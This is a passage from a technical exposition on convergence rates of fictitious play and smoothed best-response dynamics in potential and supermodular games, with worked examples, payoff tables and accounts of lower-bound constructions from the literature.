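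dΠ/ds = Σᵢ (Uᵢ − ∇Vᵢ(xᵢ))·(Bᵢ − xᵢ)

Each term of dΠ/ds is the left-hand side of the key lemma, so it is positive unless xᵢ = Bᵢ. Hofbauer and Sandholm use only this sign to prove that Π is a strict Lyapunov function for any number of players. Each term is also at least that player's share of the regularised gap, so dΠ/ds ≥ Gη.

The argument extends to weighted potential games, in which player i's payoff changes by wᵢ times the change in Φ. Multiplying a player's payoffs by wᵢ affects choices in the same way as dividing the shocks by wᵢ, so Vᵢ/wᵢ replaces Vᵢ in Π.

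### A coordination game with shocks

Change matching pennies so that both players win 1 when the coins agree and lose 1 when they differ. As before, let a and b run from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads). The potential is Φ = ab. With softmax choice, the perturbed dynamic is

da/ds = tanh(b/η) − a and db/ds = tanh(a/η) − b

At the even mixture, a = b = 0, the eigenvalues are −1 ± 1/η, so this rest point is stable only for η above 1. In matching pennies the eigenvalues were −1 ± i/η, and the rest point was stable at every noise level. For η below 1 the even mixture is unstable, and two other rest points appear in which the players mostly agree. With η = 0.5 these lie at a = b ≈ ±0.96.

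The noise level η = 1 separates the two cases. If the players start at a = b, then da/ds = tanh(a) − a, which is about −a³/3 for small a. Up to a constant, this is the second toy equation, and a falls like √(3/(2s)). Going from a = 1 to a = 0.1 takes about 151 units of s, or about 5 × 10⁶⁵ rounds. At η = 1.01 the distance eventually decays like t^(−0.0099), which is little better. Zero-sum games have no such noise levels, because in them Gη falls at least as fast as e^(−s) for every η.

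Łojasiewicz's theorem guarantees some rate for softmax choice in every potential game. The smoothed best responses keep every action's probability above a positive bound, so after a short time the path does too. In that region the velocity Bᵢ − xᵢ and the gradient of Π are comparable in size and make an acute angle, as applying the theorem requires. Every path therefore converges to a single rest point, exponentially if the Hessian of Π is invertible there, and otherwise at least as fast as some negative power of s. The exponent and constants depend on the game, and the estimate holds only once the path is near the rest point.

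Hofbauer and Sandholm show that the random process converges with probability one to a linearly stable rest point, which is a local maximum of Π, if the dynamic is smooth enough and every rest point is hyperbolic (no eigenvalue of the dynamic linearized there has real part zero). Swenson and Poor (2019), in *Smooth Fictitious Play in N × 2 Potential Games*, show that in almost every potential game where each player has two actions, the stable rest points are exactly those near pure equilibria once η is small enough.

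The coordination game shows why mixed equilibria become unstable when η is small. Near a mixed equilibrium, the matrix of the linearised dynamic is M/η − I, where M is built from the second derivatives of Φ. Since Φ is linear in each player's strategy, M has zeros on its diagonal and its eigenvalues sum to zero. Unless they are all zero, at least one is positive, and dividing it by a small enough η gives a number greater than 1, which makes the equilibrium unstable. Neither paper estimates how long play takes to get near a pure equilibrium.

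### Why no decay inequality follows

To get a rate from Φ, we would like an inequality of the form

G(x) ≥ c (Φmax − Φ(x))

with c > 0, since this would make the shortfall Φmax − Φ decay like e^(−cs). It cannot hold in general because most potential games have several equilibria. In the coordination game, the Nash gap is zero at a = b = 0, where Φ is 0 and its maximum is 1. If the players got 1 for agreeing on heads and 2 for agreeing on tails, they could also settle on heads for good, with a potential below the maximum.

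The problem remains even when the equilibrium is unique, because the potential can be nearly flat far from its maximum. *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, 2013) uses the following game, in which both players receive the payoff shown and δ is a small positive number.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 + δ | 3 |

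The only equilibrium is row 2 and column 3, with potential 3. At row 1 and column 2 the potential is 2, yet the row player can gain only δ by switching and the column player can gain nothing. The inequality therefore requires c ≤ δ.

Suppose δ = 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, and fictitious play starts at row 1 and column 1. The column player switches to column 2 in round 2. The row player stays with row 1 for about a million rounds, because the first round gave row 1 a one-point lead over row 2 and row 2 makes up only δ per round. After the row player switches to row 2, the column player takes roughly two million more rounds to switch to column 3. The players first reach the equilibrium actions at about round 3.1 million.

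Brandt and colleagues state this as an exponential lower bound, since writing down the payoff 2 + 2⁻ᵏ takes only about k binary digits while fictitious play needs more than 2ᵏ rounds. They stress that even after that many rounds, the averages are still far from the equilibrium by any reasonable measure of distance between strategies. The Nash gap, however, is tiny all along, so the players lose almost nothing by staying where they are. During the first million rounds it is 1/t, because the column player's opening move was the only regrettable choice.

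When the column player moves to column 3, the Nash gap is below one millionth. But the row player's average still contains about a million rounds of row 1, and the column player's average about three million rounds of column 2. The gap rises again to about 0.5 by round 6.3 million, then falls for good in proportion to 1/t.

### A bound exponential in 1/ε

One bound still holds in every potential game. Let R be the difference between the largest and smallest values of Φ. Since Φ rises at a rate equal to the Nash gap G, the earlier bound on the smallest value so far implies that G must have been R/s or lower at least once by time s. The gap is therefore guaranteed to have reached ε or lower by time s = R/ε, which is round exp(R/ε) for a path that starts at round 1.

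| Target ε | Rounds in a potential game with R = 1 | Rounds in a zero-sum game with initial gap 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 150 | 5 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 10 |
| 0.05 | about 5 × 10⁸ | 20 |

Halving ε squares the number of rounds in the middle column but only doubles it in the last column. The guarantee for potential games is also weaker, because the gap may rise after reaching its lowest point, as it does in the game of Brandt and colleagues.

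The same calculation works with shocks. Softmax costs lie between −η ln nᵢ and 0, so the range of Π is at most R + η Σᵢ ln nᵢ, and the smallest regularised gap up to s is at most this range divided by s. With two players, two actions each, R = 1 and η = 0.05, the regularised gap must fall to 0.1 or below by about round 44,000. When it does, the actual Nash gap is at most 0.17.

In ordinary fictitious play, each round is a discrete step that can overshoot. With two players who share the payoff matrix A, let r and c be their next actions and x and y their averages. One round changes the potential by exactly

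G/(t+1) + (r − x)·A(c − y)/(t+1)²

The numerator of the last term is never below −2R. The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... is less than 0.65, so overshooting can lower the potential by at most 1.3R in total. The sum of the terms G/(t+1) is therefore at most 2.3R, and after t rounds the smallest gap so far is at most about 2.3R/(ln t − 0.4). With R = 1, this guarantees a gap of at most ε = 0.1 by about round 1.3 × 10¹⁰ instead of round 22,000, but the bound still shrinks like 1/ln t.

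The logarithm comes from the step sizes. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), fictitious play is a special case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm with step size 1/(t+1). Frank–Wolfe maximises a function by moving part of the way towards the point that maximises a linear approximation of it, and in a potential game that point is the profile of best responses. After t rounds, the steps of fictitious play add up to only about ln t, so progress is slow when the potential rises gently. Algorithms with longer steps can converge faster and have polynomial bounds, but unlike fictitious play they don't weigh all past rounds equally.

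### Harris's obstacle

Harris, who proved the 1/t rate for zero-sum games, pointed out another obstacle in potential games, which a mixed equilibrium causes. It appears already in the coordination game without shocks. The best response dynamic is

da/ds = sign(b) − a and db/ds = sign(a) − b

Start at a = u and b = −u, with u between 0 and 1. The first player has mostly shown heads and the second mostly tails, so each now moves towards the other's habit. The solution is a = (1 + u)e^(−s) − 1 and b = −a, and both reach zero at

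s = ln(1 + u)

For example, if after 50 rounds the first player has shown heads 30 times and the second 20 times, then u = 0.2. Ten rounds later, each has shown heads in half of the 60 rounds.

At this point both players are indifferent between heads and tails. Staying put is a solution of the dynamic, because an even mixture is a best response to an even mixture. The players may also leave towards heads or towards tails, and they may do so at any moment, since the smallest move in one direction makes that direction the strict best response for both. If they leave towards heads, then after a further time σ

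a = b = 1 − e^(−σ) and G = 2e^(−σ)(1 − e^(−σ))

The gap is zero while the players rest, rises to 0.5 by the time the number of rounds has doubled since they left, and then falls towards zero. A pair that leaves at round one million has a gap of 0.5 at round two million. Because the players can rest for any length of time, no function of s that tends to zero bounds the gap for every path from this starting point.

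In discrete play, the outcome depends on how players break ties. If the first player shows heads and the second shows tails at every tie, both switch in the next round and the tie returns. They therefore never coordinate, as in the symmetric example of Fudenberg and Kreps.

### Harris's conjecture and its constant

Harris nevertheless conjectured that every path in a weighted potential game converges exponentially in s, with a constant that may depend on the path. Under this conjecture, a path that rests for a long time would have a large constant.

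Swenson and Kar (2017), in *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, proved a version of this for almost every potential game and almost every starting point:

distance from x(s) to the set of Nash equilibria ≤ c e^(−s)

The constant c depends on the game and the starting point, but not on any choices made along the path. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume. The theorem excludes the line a = −b in the coordination game, for instance.

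The proof first shows that these exceptions are rare, a step due to Swenson and colleagues. They consider regular games, where every equilibrium meets two conditions. Unused actions must earn strictly less than those in use, and the second derivatives of Φ with respect to the probabilities in use must form an invertible matrix. John Harsanyi had shown that almost all games are regular, but potential games make up a set of zero volume among all games, so his theorem did not rule out that every potential game is irregular. In a companion paper, the same three researchers show that almost every potential game is regular.

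In a regular game, any path that converges to a mixed equilibrium reaches it in finite time. But the dynamic cannot shrink a set of starting points with positive volume to zero volume in finite time. While the best responses stay fixed, all distances shrink by the factor e^(−s) over time s, so volumes stay positive, and Swenson and colleagues show that this remains true when best responses change. The starting points that lead to a mixed equilibrium must therefore have zero volume. From almost every starting point, the path is unique and converges to a pure equilibrium.

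Swenson and Kar need only a few more lines. Near a pure equilibrium x* of a regular game, x* is the only best response. There is thus a time τ after which every player always moves towards x*, and from then on

x(s) − x* = e^(−(s−τ)) (x(τ) − x*)

The theorem follows with

c = e^τ × (largest distance from x* up to time τ)

The proof shows that τ is finite but doesn't bound it. Measured in rounds, the history must grow by a factor of e^τ before the players settle on their equilibrium actions. The exponential rate therefore applies only after that, when players repeat the same actions and the weight of their old choices in the averages shrinks like 1/t.

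In the coordination game the constant is small. From any starting point off the line a = −b, both players settle permanently on the same side before the number of rounds has doubled, so e^τ is at most 2. In the game of Brandt and colleagues with δ = 2⁻²⁰, e^τ is about three million for a path that starts at round 1.

Swenson and colleagues say their results resolve Harris's conjecture, while Swenson and Kar call theirs a partial resolution. "Partial" is more accurate, because the conjecture covered every path in every weighted potential game.

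### A payoff matrix that forces a long spiral

Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that the averages in discrete fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every potential game. According to Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, that theorem has the same defect, because it gives a rate of 1/t after some round T* that depends on the course of play in an unknown way. They show how large T* can be, using a matrix whose entries increase along a spiral. This is their six-by-six example, in which both players again receive the payoff shown.

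| | Col 1 | Col 2 | Col 3 | Col 4 | Col 5 | Col 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Play starts in the bottom left corner, at payoff 1. From each entry except 11, exactly one player can improve, and only by moving to the next number. The players must therefore visit every number in order until they reach 11, the only pure equilibrium.

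Each step takes longer than the one before because the player who should switch has to outweigh a longer history of play. When the players reach the entry 4, in row 5 and column 6, the row player has just spent five rounds in row 1. Against row 1, column 6 gave a payoff of 3 per round and column 2 gave nothing, so column 6 leads by 15 points. Against row 5, column 2 gives 5 and column 6 gives 4, so the lead shrinks by one point per round and the column player needs 15 rounds to switch.

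In general, if Nₖ is the number of rounds at payoff k, then

Nₖ = (k − 1)(Nₖ₋₁ + Nₖ₋₂)

This assumes that players break ties in favour of the new action, which is the fastest case.

| Payoff | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 76 | 455 | 3,186 | 25,487 | 229,384 | 2,293,839 |

The players first choose the equilibrium actions in round 2,552,449. The numbers grow like 0.63 k!, so with ten actions per player, they first do so after about 4 × 10¹⁵ rounds.

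The Nash gap stays substantial in this case, unlike in the game of Brandt and colleagues. It falls towards the end of each step and jumps up again after the next switch. In the six-by-six game, with payoffs from 0 to 11, it stays above 0.2 for the first 2.5 million rounds and climbs back to about 0.6 after the players reach a payoff of 11. The general bound exp(R/ε) allows much slower convergence. For R = 11 and ε = 0.2, it is e⁵⁵, or about 8 × 10²³.

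Panageas and colleagues prove that for n actions per player, with n even, the number of rounds needed to get close to equilibrium grows at least in proportion to

4ⁿ ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴

The bound holds for every tie-breaking rule. It depends on starting in the corner, but a random starting pair is the corner with probability 1/n², so a random start reduces the expected number of rounds by a factor of at most n².

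### Follow-the-regularised-leader

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues show in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* that randomising smoothly need not help players escape the spiral, even though it makes them try every action now and then.

In follow-the-regularised-leader, each player adds up what every action would have earned against the opponents' past mixed strategies. With these totals in a vector S, the player chooses the mixed strategy x that maximises

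x·S − V(x)/ρ

where ρ is the learning rate. Dividing by t gives the cost model of payoff shocks, applied to average payoffs, with noise level 1/(ρt). If ρ = t^(−α), the noise level is t^(α−1). Their lower bound covers every α from 0 up to but not including 1, so the noise always vanishes. The excluded case α = 1 has constant noise, as stochastic fictitious play does.

The spiral alone does not slow these players down, because they start from an even mixture and reach the largest payoff within a constant number of rounds. The construction therefore adds one row and one column of large negative payoffs. After the first round, these make every action except those at the start of the spiral look bad, and the players then follow the spiral. An action whose total payoff trails the leading action's by γ has probability at most a constant divided by ργ. The deficits of actions further along the spiral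 grow in proportion to t, faster than the learning rate falls, so the players hardly ever try them.

For two players with m actions each, the result is a lower bound of 2^(Ω(m log m)) rounds, where Ω(m log m) means at least a constant multiple of m log m. The bound holds for gaps as large as one over some polynomial in m, and for every cost V that treats all actions alike. One such cost is the softmax cost, which makes the rule the multiplicative weights algorithm.

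This slowness is surprising because the potential behaves well. If ρ is constant and small enough, then in every round

Φ(new x) − Φ(old x) ≥ |new x − old x|²/(2ρ)

The moves must therefore shrink to zero. For some related algorithms, such as gradient ascent, a small move means that the players are close to equilibrium. Under follow-the-regularised-leader, players can make small moves while far from equilibrium, and Anagnostides and colleagues call the states where play stalls spurious fixed points.

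Suppose action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns 0 for 1,000 rounds. With softmax choice and ρ = 0.1, the probability of action 2 is then about e⁻¹⁰⁰. If the payoffs swap, the player's strategy barely changes in the next round, even though it puts almost all its weight on the wrong action. The player needs close to another 1,000 rounds to switch.

The paper also gives an upper bound for any learning rule whose average regret tends to zero. The bound requires changing the updates so that players take turns and adopt the rule's new proposal only if it earns at least ε more than their current strategy.

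Every adopted change raises Φ by at least ε, so there can be at most R/ε changes. To bound the wait between them, suppose the players remain at a profile where one player could gain more than 2ε. Each proposal that player rejects falls short of the best one by at least ε, so the regret of the proposals grows by at least ε per round. The regret from the first T rounds may be negative, but its magnitude is at most a multiple of T. Once the later growth offsets it, the rule must propose something better. A wait that begins at round T therefore ends by round T(1 + P/ε), where P depends on the game.

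With at most R/ε waits, the total is at most proportional to

(1 + P/ε)^(R/ε) ≤ exp(PR/ε²)

Anagnostides and colleagues state the result as exp(O(1/ε²)), where O(1/ε²) means at most a constant multiple of 1/ε². The left-hand side is smaller, with an exponent of order (1/ε) log(1/ε). When ε is of order 1/m, this exponent is of order m log m, as in the lower bound. The exponents have the same form because in both arguments each wait is a multiple of all the time that has passed before it.

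### Many players

The spiral can become much longer with more players. If n players have two actions each, the action combinations are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and a switch by one player moves along an edge. Anagnostides and colleagues use a path along the edges in which two corners are neighbours only if one directly follows the other. Coding theorists call such a path a snake in the box, and its length can be a fixed fraction of the 2ⁿ corners.

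Every player's payoff is the position of the current corner on the snake, or 0 if the corner is not on it. If fictitious play starts at the beginning of the snake, then at each corner before the last, exactly one player can gain by switching, and that switch moves play to the next corner. Play stays at the kth corner for at least (k − 1)! rounds, so the total is at least (C·2ⁿ)! rounds for some constant C > 0, which is doubly exponential in the number of players n. For five players, the longest snake has 14 corners, and play stays at the 13th for at least 12! rounds, about 479 million.

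The payoffs in this game grow with the length of the path. When they are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound applies to gaps of about 1/2ⁿ, so it does not rule out faster convergence to a gap such as 0.01 when there are many players. It is an open question whether follow-the-regularised-leader with a small learning rate can also take doubly exponential time, because players who mix their actions are more likely to discover a later part of the path.

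## Supermodular games: an ordering argument instead of a Lyapunov function

For supermodular games, Hofbauer and Sandholm use an ordering argument instead of a Lyapunov function to prove that almost every path of the perturbed best response dynamic converges. The argument does not give a convergence rate.

### Games in which high actions reinforce each other

In a supermodular game, a player gains more from raising their action when an opponent raises theirs. Berger (2004) notes in *Two More Classes of Games with the Fictitious Play Property* that models of bank runs, research races and products that become more useful as more people buy them often have this structure.

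Suppose two colleagues on a joint project each choose an effort level. The table shows one colleague's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Own effort | Partner chooses 1 | Partner chooses 2 | Partner chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | −1 | 5 | 11 |
| 3 | −5 | 4 | 13 |

Going from effort 1 to 2 changes a player's payoff by −1, 2 or 5 when the partner's effort is 1, 2 or 3, respectively. Going from 2 to 3 changes it by −4, −1 or 2. Both gains increase with the partner's effort, so the game is supermodular. It has three pure equilibria, one at each effort level. This example is also a potential game, but many supermodular games are not.

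### Smoothed best responses preserve the order

Hofbauer and Sandholm compare mixed strategies using stochastic dominance. One strategy lies above another if, for every action, it puts at least as much probability on the actions higher than that one. For example, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) lies above (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) because it puts 0.8 instead of 0.5 on efforts above 1, and 0.3 instead of 0.2 on efforts above 2. Some pairs have no order, such as (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), because the first puts less probability above effort 1 but more above effort 2.

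Their first theorem states that if the opponents' strategies move up in this order, so does a player's smoothed best response. The proof has two parts:

1. The expected gain from a higher action is an average over the opponents' actions, and the quantity being averaged increases with those actions. Moving probability to higher actions therefore raises it. If z_a is the resulting change in the payoff of action a, then z_a increases with a.
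2. With d_ab again the density of ties between actions a and b, the probability of choosing action m or a lower one changes at the rate

Σ_{a≤m<b} d_ab (z_a − z_b)

Exchanges among the actions up to m cancel, so only exchanges between those actions and the ones above m remain. Each remaining term is negative because z_b exceeds z_a, so probability moves to higher actions.

In the effort game with softmax choice and η = 1, suppose the partner's average strategy rises from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The payoffs of the three effort levels then rise by 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6, and the player's choice probabilities change from (0.22, 0.67, 0.10) to (0.06, 0.63, 0.31).

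The second part requires every d_ab to be positive. Random shocks guarantee this, but some smooth costs V do not, because under them a better payoff for one action can raise the probability of another. The theorem also depends on the learning rule. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that the replicator dynamic does not preserve the order when players have more than two actions.

### Squeezing every path between two others

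We can describe each player's strategy by the probabilities of playing above action 1, above action 2, and so on. In these coordinates, the perturbed best response dynamic is cooperative, meaning that an increase in one coordinate never lowers the growth rate of another. It is also irreducible, meaning that no group of coordinates evolves independently of the rest. These two properties make the dynamic strongly monotone, meaning that if one path starts at or above another in every coordinate, and their starting points differ, it is strictly above the other in every coordinate at all later times.

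When a path starts with everyone at the lowest action, every later state x(σ) lies above the starting state x(0). Paths that start at x(σ) and x(0) keep this order, so x(s + σ) lies above x(s) for every s. The path therefore never falls, and since the probabilities cannot exceed 1, it converges to the lowest rest point. In the same way, a path that starts with everyone at the highest action falls to the highest rest point.

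Every other path stays between these two. All chain recurrent states therefore lie between the lowest and highest rest points, and if those two points are the same, every path converges to it.

When there are several rest points, Hofbauer and Sandholm rely on a theorem by Morris Hirsch, which implies that the starting points from which the path converges to a rest point form an open and dense set. The other starting points have zero volume and lie on a finite or countable number of surfaces with one dimension less than the state space. Convergence from every starting point needs more structure. According to *Convergence in strongly monotone systems with an increasing first integral* (2009), one sufficient condition is that the coordinates form a chain in which each interacts only with its neighbours.

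The order restricts motion very little on the exceptional surfaces. *On a Smale Theorem and Nonhomogeneous Equilibria in Cooperative Systems* (2007) takes a smooth differential equation on part of a hyperplane and builds a strongly monotone system that follows it there. That system need not come from a game, but Hofbauer and Sandholm show that a simple game can also have cycles on these surfaces.

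### Five players in a ring

In one example, at least five players stand in a ring. Each chooses heads or tails and gets 1 for matching the next player and 0 otherwise. Player 2's choice affects player 1's payoff, but not the other way around, so the game has no potential function. It is supermodular in the weak sense that a player's gain from a higher action never falls when others switch to higher ones.

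Let qᵢ be player i's average probability of heads. If g is the density of the difference between the two payoff shocks and F its distribution function, the dynamic is

dqᵢ/ds = F(2qᵢ₊₁ − 1) − qᵢ

Assume that g is symmetric, decreases away from zero and has g(0) > 1/2. There are then three rest points. Two of them are stable, and in these the players mostly agree on heads or mostly agree on tails. The third is the even mixture, where the eigenvalues for p players are

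2g(0) exp(2πik/p) − 1, for k = 0, 1, ..., p − 1

The eigenvalue for k = 0 is positive and belongs to the direction in which all players lean towards the same side. The other eigenvalues belong to directions along the surface that separates the two basins of attraction. The even mixture also repels paths along this surface if 2g(0) cos(2π/p) > 1. For p = 5, the condition is g(0) > 1.62.

For softmax choice g(0) = 1/(4η), so the condition becomes η < ½ cos(2π/p).

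| Players | g(0) must exceed | Softmax noise level η must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.62 | 0.155 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.354 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.433 |

With three or four players, cos(2π/p) is not positive, so the condition never holds. With five players and η = 0.1, the eigenvalues are 4, 0.55 ± 4.76i and −5.05 ± 2.94i. The middle pair has a positive real part, so paths on the surface spiral away from the even mixture. Hofbauer and Sandholm use the theory of positive feedback loops to show that almost all of these paths approach a periodic orbit.

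Without shocks we can write such a cycle down. As before, let a run from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), so that daᵢ/ds = sign(aᵢ₊₁) − aᵢ. Start the five players at

(0, 0.280, 0.179, −0.152, −0.389)

with player 1 just turning towards heads. By the time the number of rounds has grown by a factor of 1.39, every player has taken over the value that the next player had. After five such shifts the pattern is back where it began, and the players have played about 5.2 times as many rounds. The Nash gap stays at about 0.46 throughout.

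Dynamics with a periodic orbit have no strict Lyapunov function, because the function would have to strictly increase or strictly decrease along the orbit and still return to its starting value. The ring game with small shocks has such an orbit, so it has no strict Lyapunov function, and no formula can give one for every supermodular game.

### What stochastic fictitious play does

A path of zero volume can still matter, even though random play cannot follow it exactly. The limit theorem that connects random play to these paths guarantees only that play ends up inside the chain recurrent set, which can include parts of the exceptional surfaces. Hofbauer and Sandholm therefore prove that, with probability one, the averages approach either the set of rest points or one of these surfaces.

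They can rule out the second possibility in two cases. If there is only one rest point, the averages converge to it. If the state space has one or two dimensions and the dynamic is smooth enough, the averages converge to a rest point that is not linearly unstable. A game between two players with two actions each is within the dimension limit, as is a single population with at most three actions. The effort game between two distinct players has four dimensions, which exceeds the limit.

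Michel Benaïm had conjectured that random play cannot settle on the surfaces in any dimension, and had proved it under extra assumptions. Benaïm and Faure (2010), in *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games*, removed the dimension limit. Their proof concerns the parts of the surfaces that repel nearby paths:

- Over a fixed length of rescaled time, the distance from the surface grows by at least a fixed factor.
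- During one unit of rescaled time, random choices shift the averages by an amount of order 1/√t. The shift can go in any direction, because players choose every action with positive probability.
- All later random shifts together are of the same order. At each stage there is therefore at least a fixed chance that play lands far enough from the surface for the outward drift to prevail.

Since there are infinitely many stages, play leaves the surface with probability one. Earlier proofs needed the surface to be smoother than these boundaries are known to be.

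Benaïm and Faure conclude that in every strictly supermodular game the limit points almost surely form an ordered arc of rest points, none of them linearly unstable. With an analytic choice rule such as softmax, the arc is a single point. *Stochastic Stability of Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2024) gives a similar result for systems with persistent noise. As the noise goes to zero, the long-run distribution concentrates on ordered arcs of stable rest points. Neither result gives a convergence rate.

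### Play without shocks

Convergence of plain fictitious play in supermodular games is still only partly proved. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved it in 1991 for games with a single equilibrium, the best-understood case. They had shown a year earlier that if players repeatedly discard actions that are always worse than some other action, the lowest and highest surviving actions form equilibria. So if there is only one equilibrium, each player is left with a single action.

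For example, suppose we add a bonus of 2 per effort level to the game above. Effort 2 now always beats effort 1, and effort 3 beats effort 2 against any partner who no longer plays effort 1. If both players start at effort 1, they play effort 2 in rounds 2 and 3, and both play effort 3 in every round from round 5 at the latest.

With two players, the same reasoning gives a crude bound. Suppose that from round T on, the opponent avoids the discarded actions and some action a earns at least δ less per round than another action b. If a's lead over b grew by at most R per round until then, it is gone by about round T(1 + R/δ). With k such stages, play settles after roughly (1 + R/δ)ᵏ rounds, and the distance from average play to equilibrium then shrinks like 1/t.

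When a game has several equilibria, the proofs use extra assumptions. Vijay Krishna's unpublished 1992 paper assumes diminishing returns: each further step up gains less than the one before, as in the effort game. At most two actions can then tie for best, and they are neighbours, so in the long run players move only one level at a time. Krishna also assumes that players break ties in favour of the higher action. Berger, in *Learning in Games with Strategic Complementarities Revisited*, replaces this rule with the assumption that no two payoffs tie against the same opposing action. Some such assumption is necessary, because Monderer and Sela found a two-by-two supermodular game with ties in which fictitious play need not converge.

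Sunku Hahn proved convergence for three actions per player in 1999, and Berger extended this to games where one player has three actions or both have four, provided there are no ties. Berger's proof follows the players' switches between actions. Suppose one player switches while the other keeps playing j. The new action's expected payoff has just caught up with the old one's, so the new action must earn more against j, which makes the switch an improvement. Berger shows that when both players switch at once, a sequence of improvements still connects the old pair of actions to the new one. If the game contains no cycle of improvements, play must stop at a pure equilibrium.

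This argument also bounds how long play takes to settle. Let R be the largest payoff difference between two of a player's actions against the same opposing action, and δ the smallest. Each time play reaches a pair of actions that is not an equilibrium, it leaves before the number of rounds has grown by a factor of 1 + R/δ. If the players have n and m actions, continuous play in pure actions that starts at round 1 therefore settles by round (1 + R/δ)^(nm−1). For the effort game, this bound is 8⁸, or about 17 million.

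Larger games can contain improvement cycles. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) reproduces Berger's example, with the row player's payoff listed first in each cell.

| | Col 1 | Col 2 | Col 3 | Col 4 | Col 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 4 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Row 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Row 4 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |

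From row 2 and column 5, the players can take turns improving their payoffs by moving to row 3, column 2, row 4, column 3, row 2 and back to column 5. Fictitious play need not follow this cycle, but the improvement argument cannot rule this out.

In 2008 Hahn published a proof for all two-player supermodular games, based on the claim that a player who adopts the highest action never leaves it. Berger (2010), in *The convergence of fictitious play in games with strategic complementarities*, found that one step of the proof derives a contradiction from an inequality that is consistent with the earlier results, and that another depends on a mistyped subscript. But he knew of no counterexample to the general claim, and Biggar and Shames still describe the question as unresolved. The ring game does not answer it, because the conjecture concerns two players.

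A partial result covers games in which each player's payoff is a product of numbers, one for each player's action. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) proves that supermodular games of this kind have no improvement cycles. If there are no ties, Berger's argument then shows that continuous fictitious play converges.

### Why the order gives no rate

If the rest point is unique, the squeeze argument bounds the distance from any path to it by the distance between the highest and lowest paths. A convergence rate for those two paths therefore gives a rate for every path, but the argument does not establish a rate for those two.

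The ring game with softmax choice shows how much this leaves open. If all players start alike, they stay alike, and the dynamic reduces to

da/ds = tanh(a/(2η)) − a

The highest path starts at a = 1 and the lowest at a = −1. For η > 1/2, the difference between them shrinks at least as fast as t^(−(1 − 1/(2η))), because tanh has slope at most 1. This bound is 1/√t for η = 1 and t^(−1/6) for η = 0.6. At η = 1/2, the equation is the same as for the two-player coordination game at its critical noise level, and the difference shrinks only like 1/√(ln t). The even mixture is the only rest point in all three cases, so the convergence theorem gives the same result for each.

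For η below 1/2, the highest and lowest paths converge to different rest points, so the squeeze no longer forces other paths to converge. Paths that start near the boundary between the two basins can also take a very long time to move away from it. With η = 0.49, a shared bias of a = 0.01 grows at a rate of at most 0.0204a, so the number of rounds must grow by a factor of at least 10⁴⁹ before the bias reaches 0.1.

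An ordering argument can bound the number of rounds when players respond to the latest actions instead of to averages. Suppose everyone starts at the lowest action and then repeatedly best-responds to the others' last actions, choosing the lowest best response when there is a tie. Actions only move up, and at least one rises in every round until play stops changing. Play therefore reaches the lowest equilibrium after at most Σᵢ (nᵢ − 1) rounds of changes, where nᵢ is player i's number of actions. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (2026) traces such one-directional processes back to Donald Topkis's work of 1979. In fictitious play, each step up must outweigh the whole history of play before it can lead to the next, and how long that takes depends on the sizes of the payoffs, which the ordering argument does not use.

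## From the differential equation back to repeated play

The Lyapunov proofs above concern solutions of a differential equation. Players in a repeated game generate something else, a random sequence of averages that changes once per round. To connect the two, we split each round's action into its expected value and a remainder. Write F(x) = BRη(x) − x and ξ(t+1) = a(t+1) − BRη(Z(t)). The recursion for average play becomes

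Z(t+1) − Z(t) = (1/(t+1)) · (F(Z(t)) + ξ(t+1))

The remainder ξ has mean zero given the past. Without it, the recursion would be Euler's method for solving dx/ds = F(x), with a step of 1/(t+1). The theory of such recursions, stochastic approximation, began with a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro. Benaïm and Faure credit Lennart Ljung with introducing, in 1977, the idea of studying them through the differential equation.

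The remainder in round k moves the averages by ξ(k)/k. For the probability of a single action, ξ has a standard deviation of at most 1/2, and the sum of 1/k² over all k after t is about 1/t. The combined shift in that probability from all remainders after round 10,000 therefore has a standard deviation of at most 0.005.

Over any fixed stretch of rescaled time, the averages thus follow a solution of the differential equation more and more closely as t grows. A path with this property is called an asymptotic pseudotrajectory. Such a path may not converge to a rest point even if every solution does, because small deviations recur in every stretch and can carry the path from one solution to another.

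### The limit set theorem

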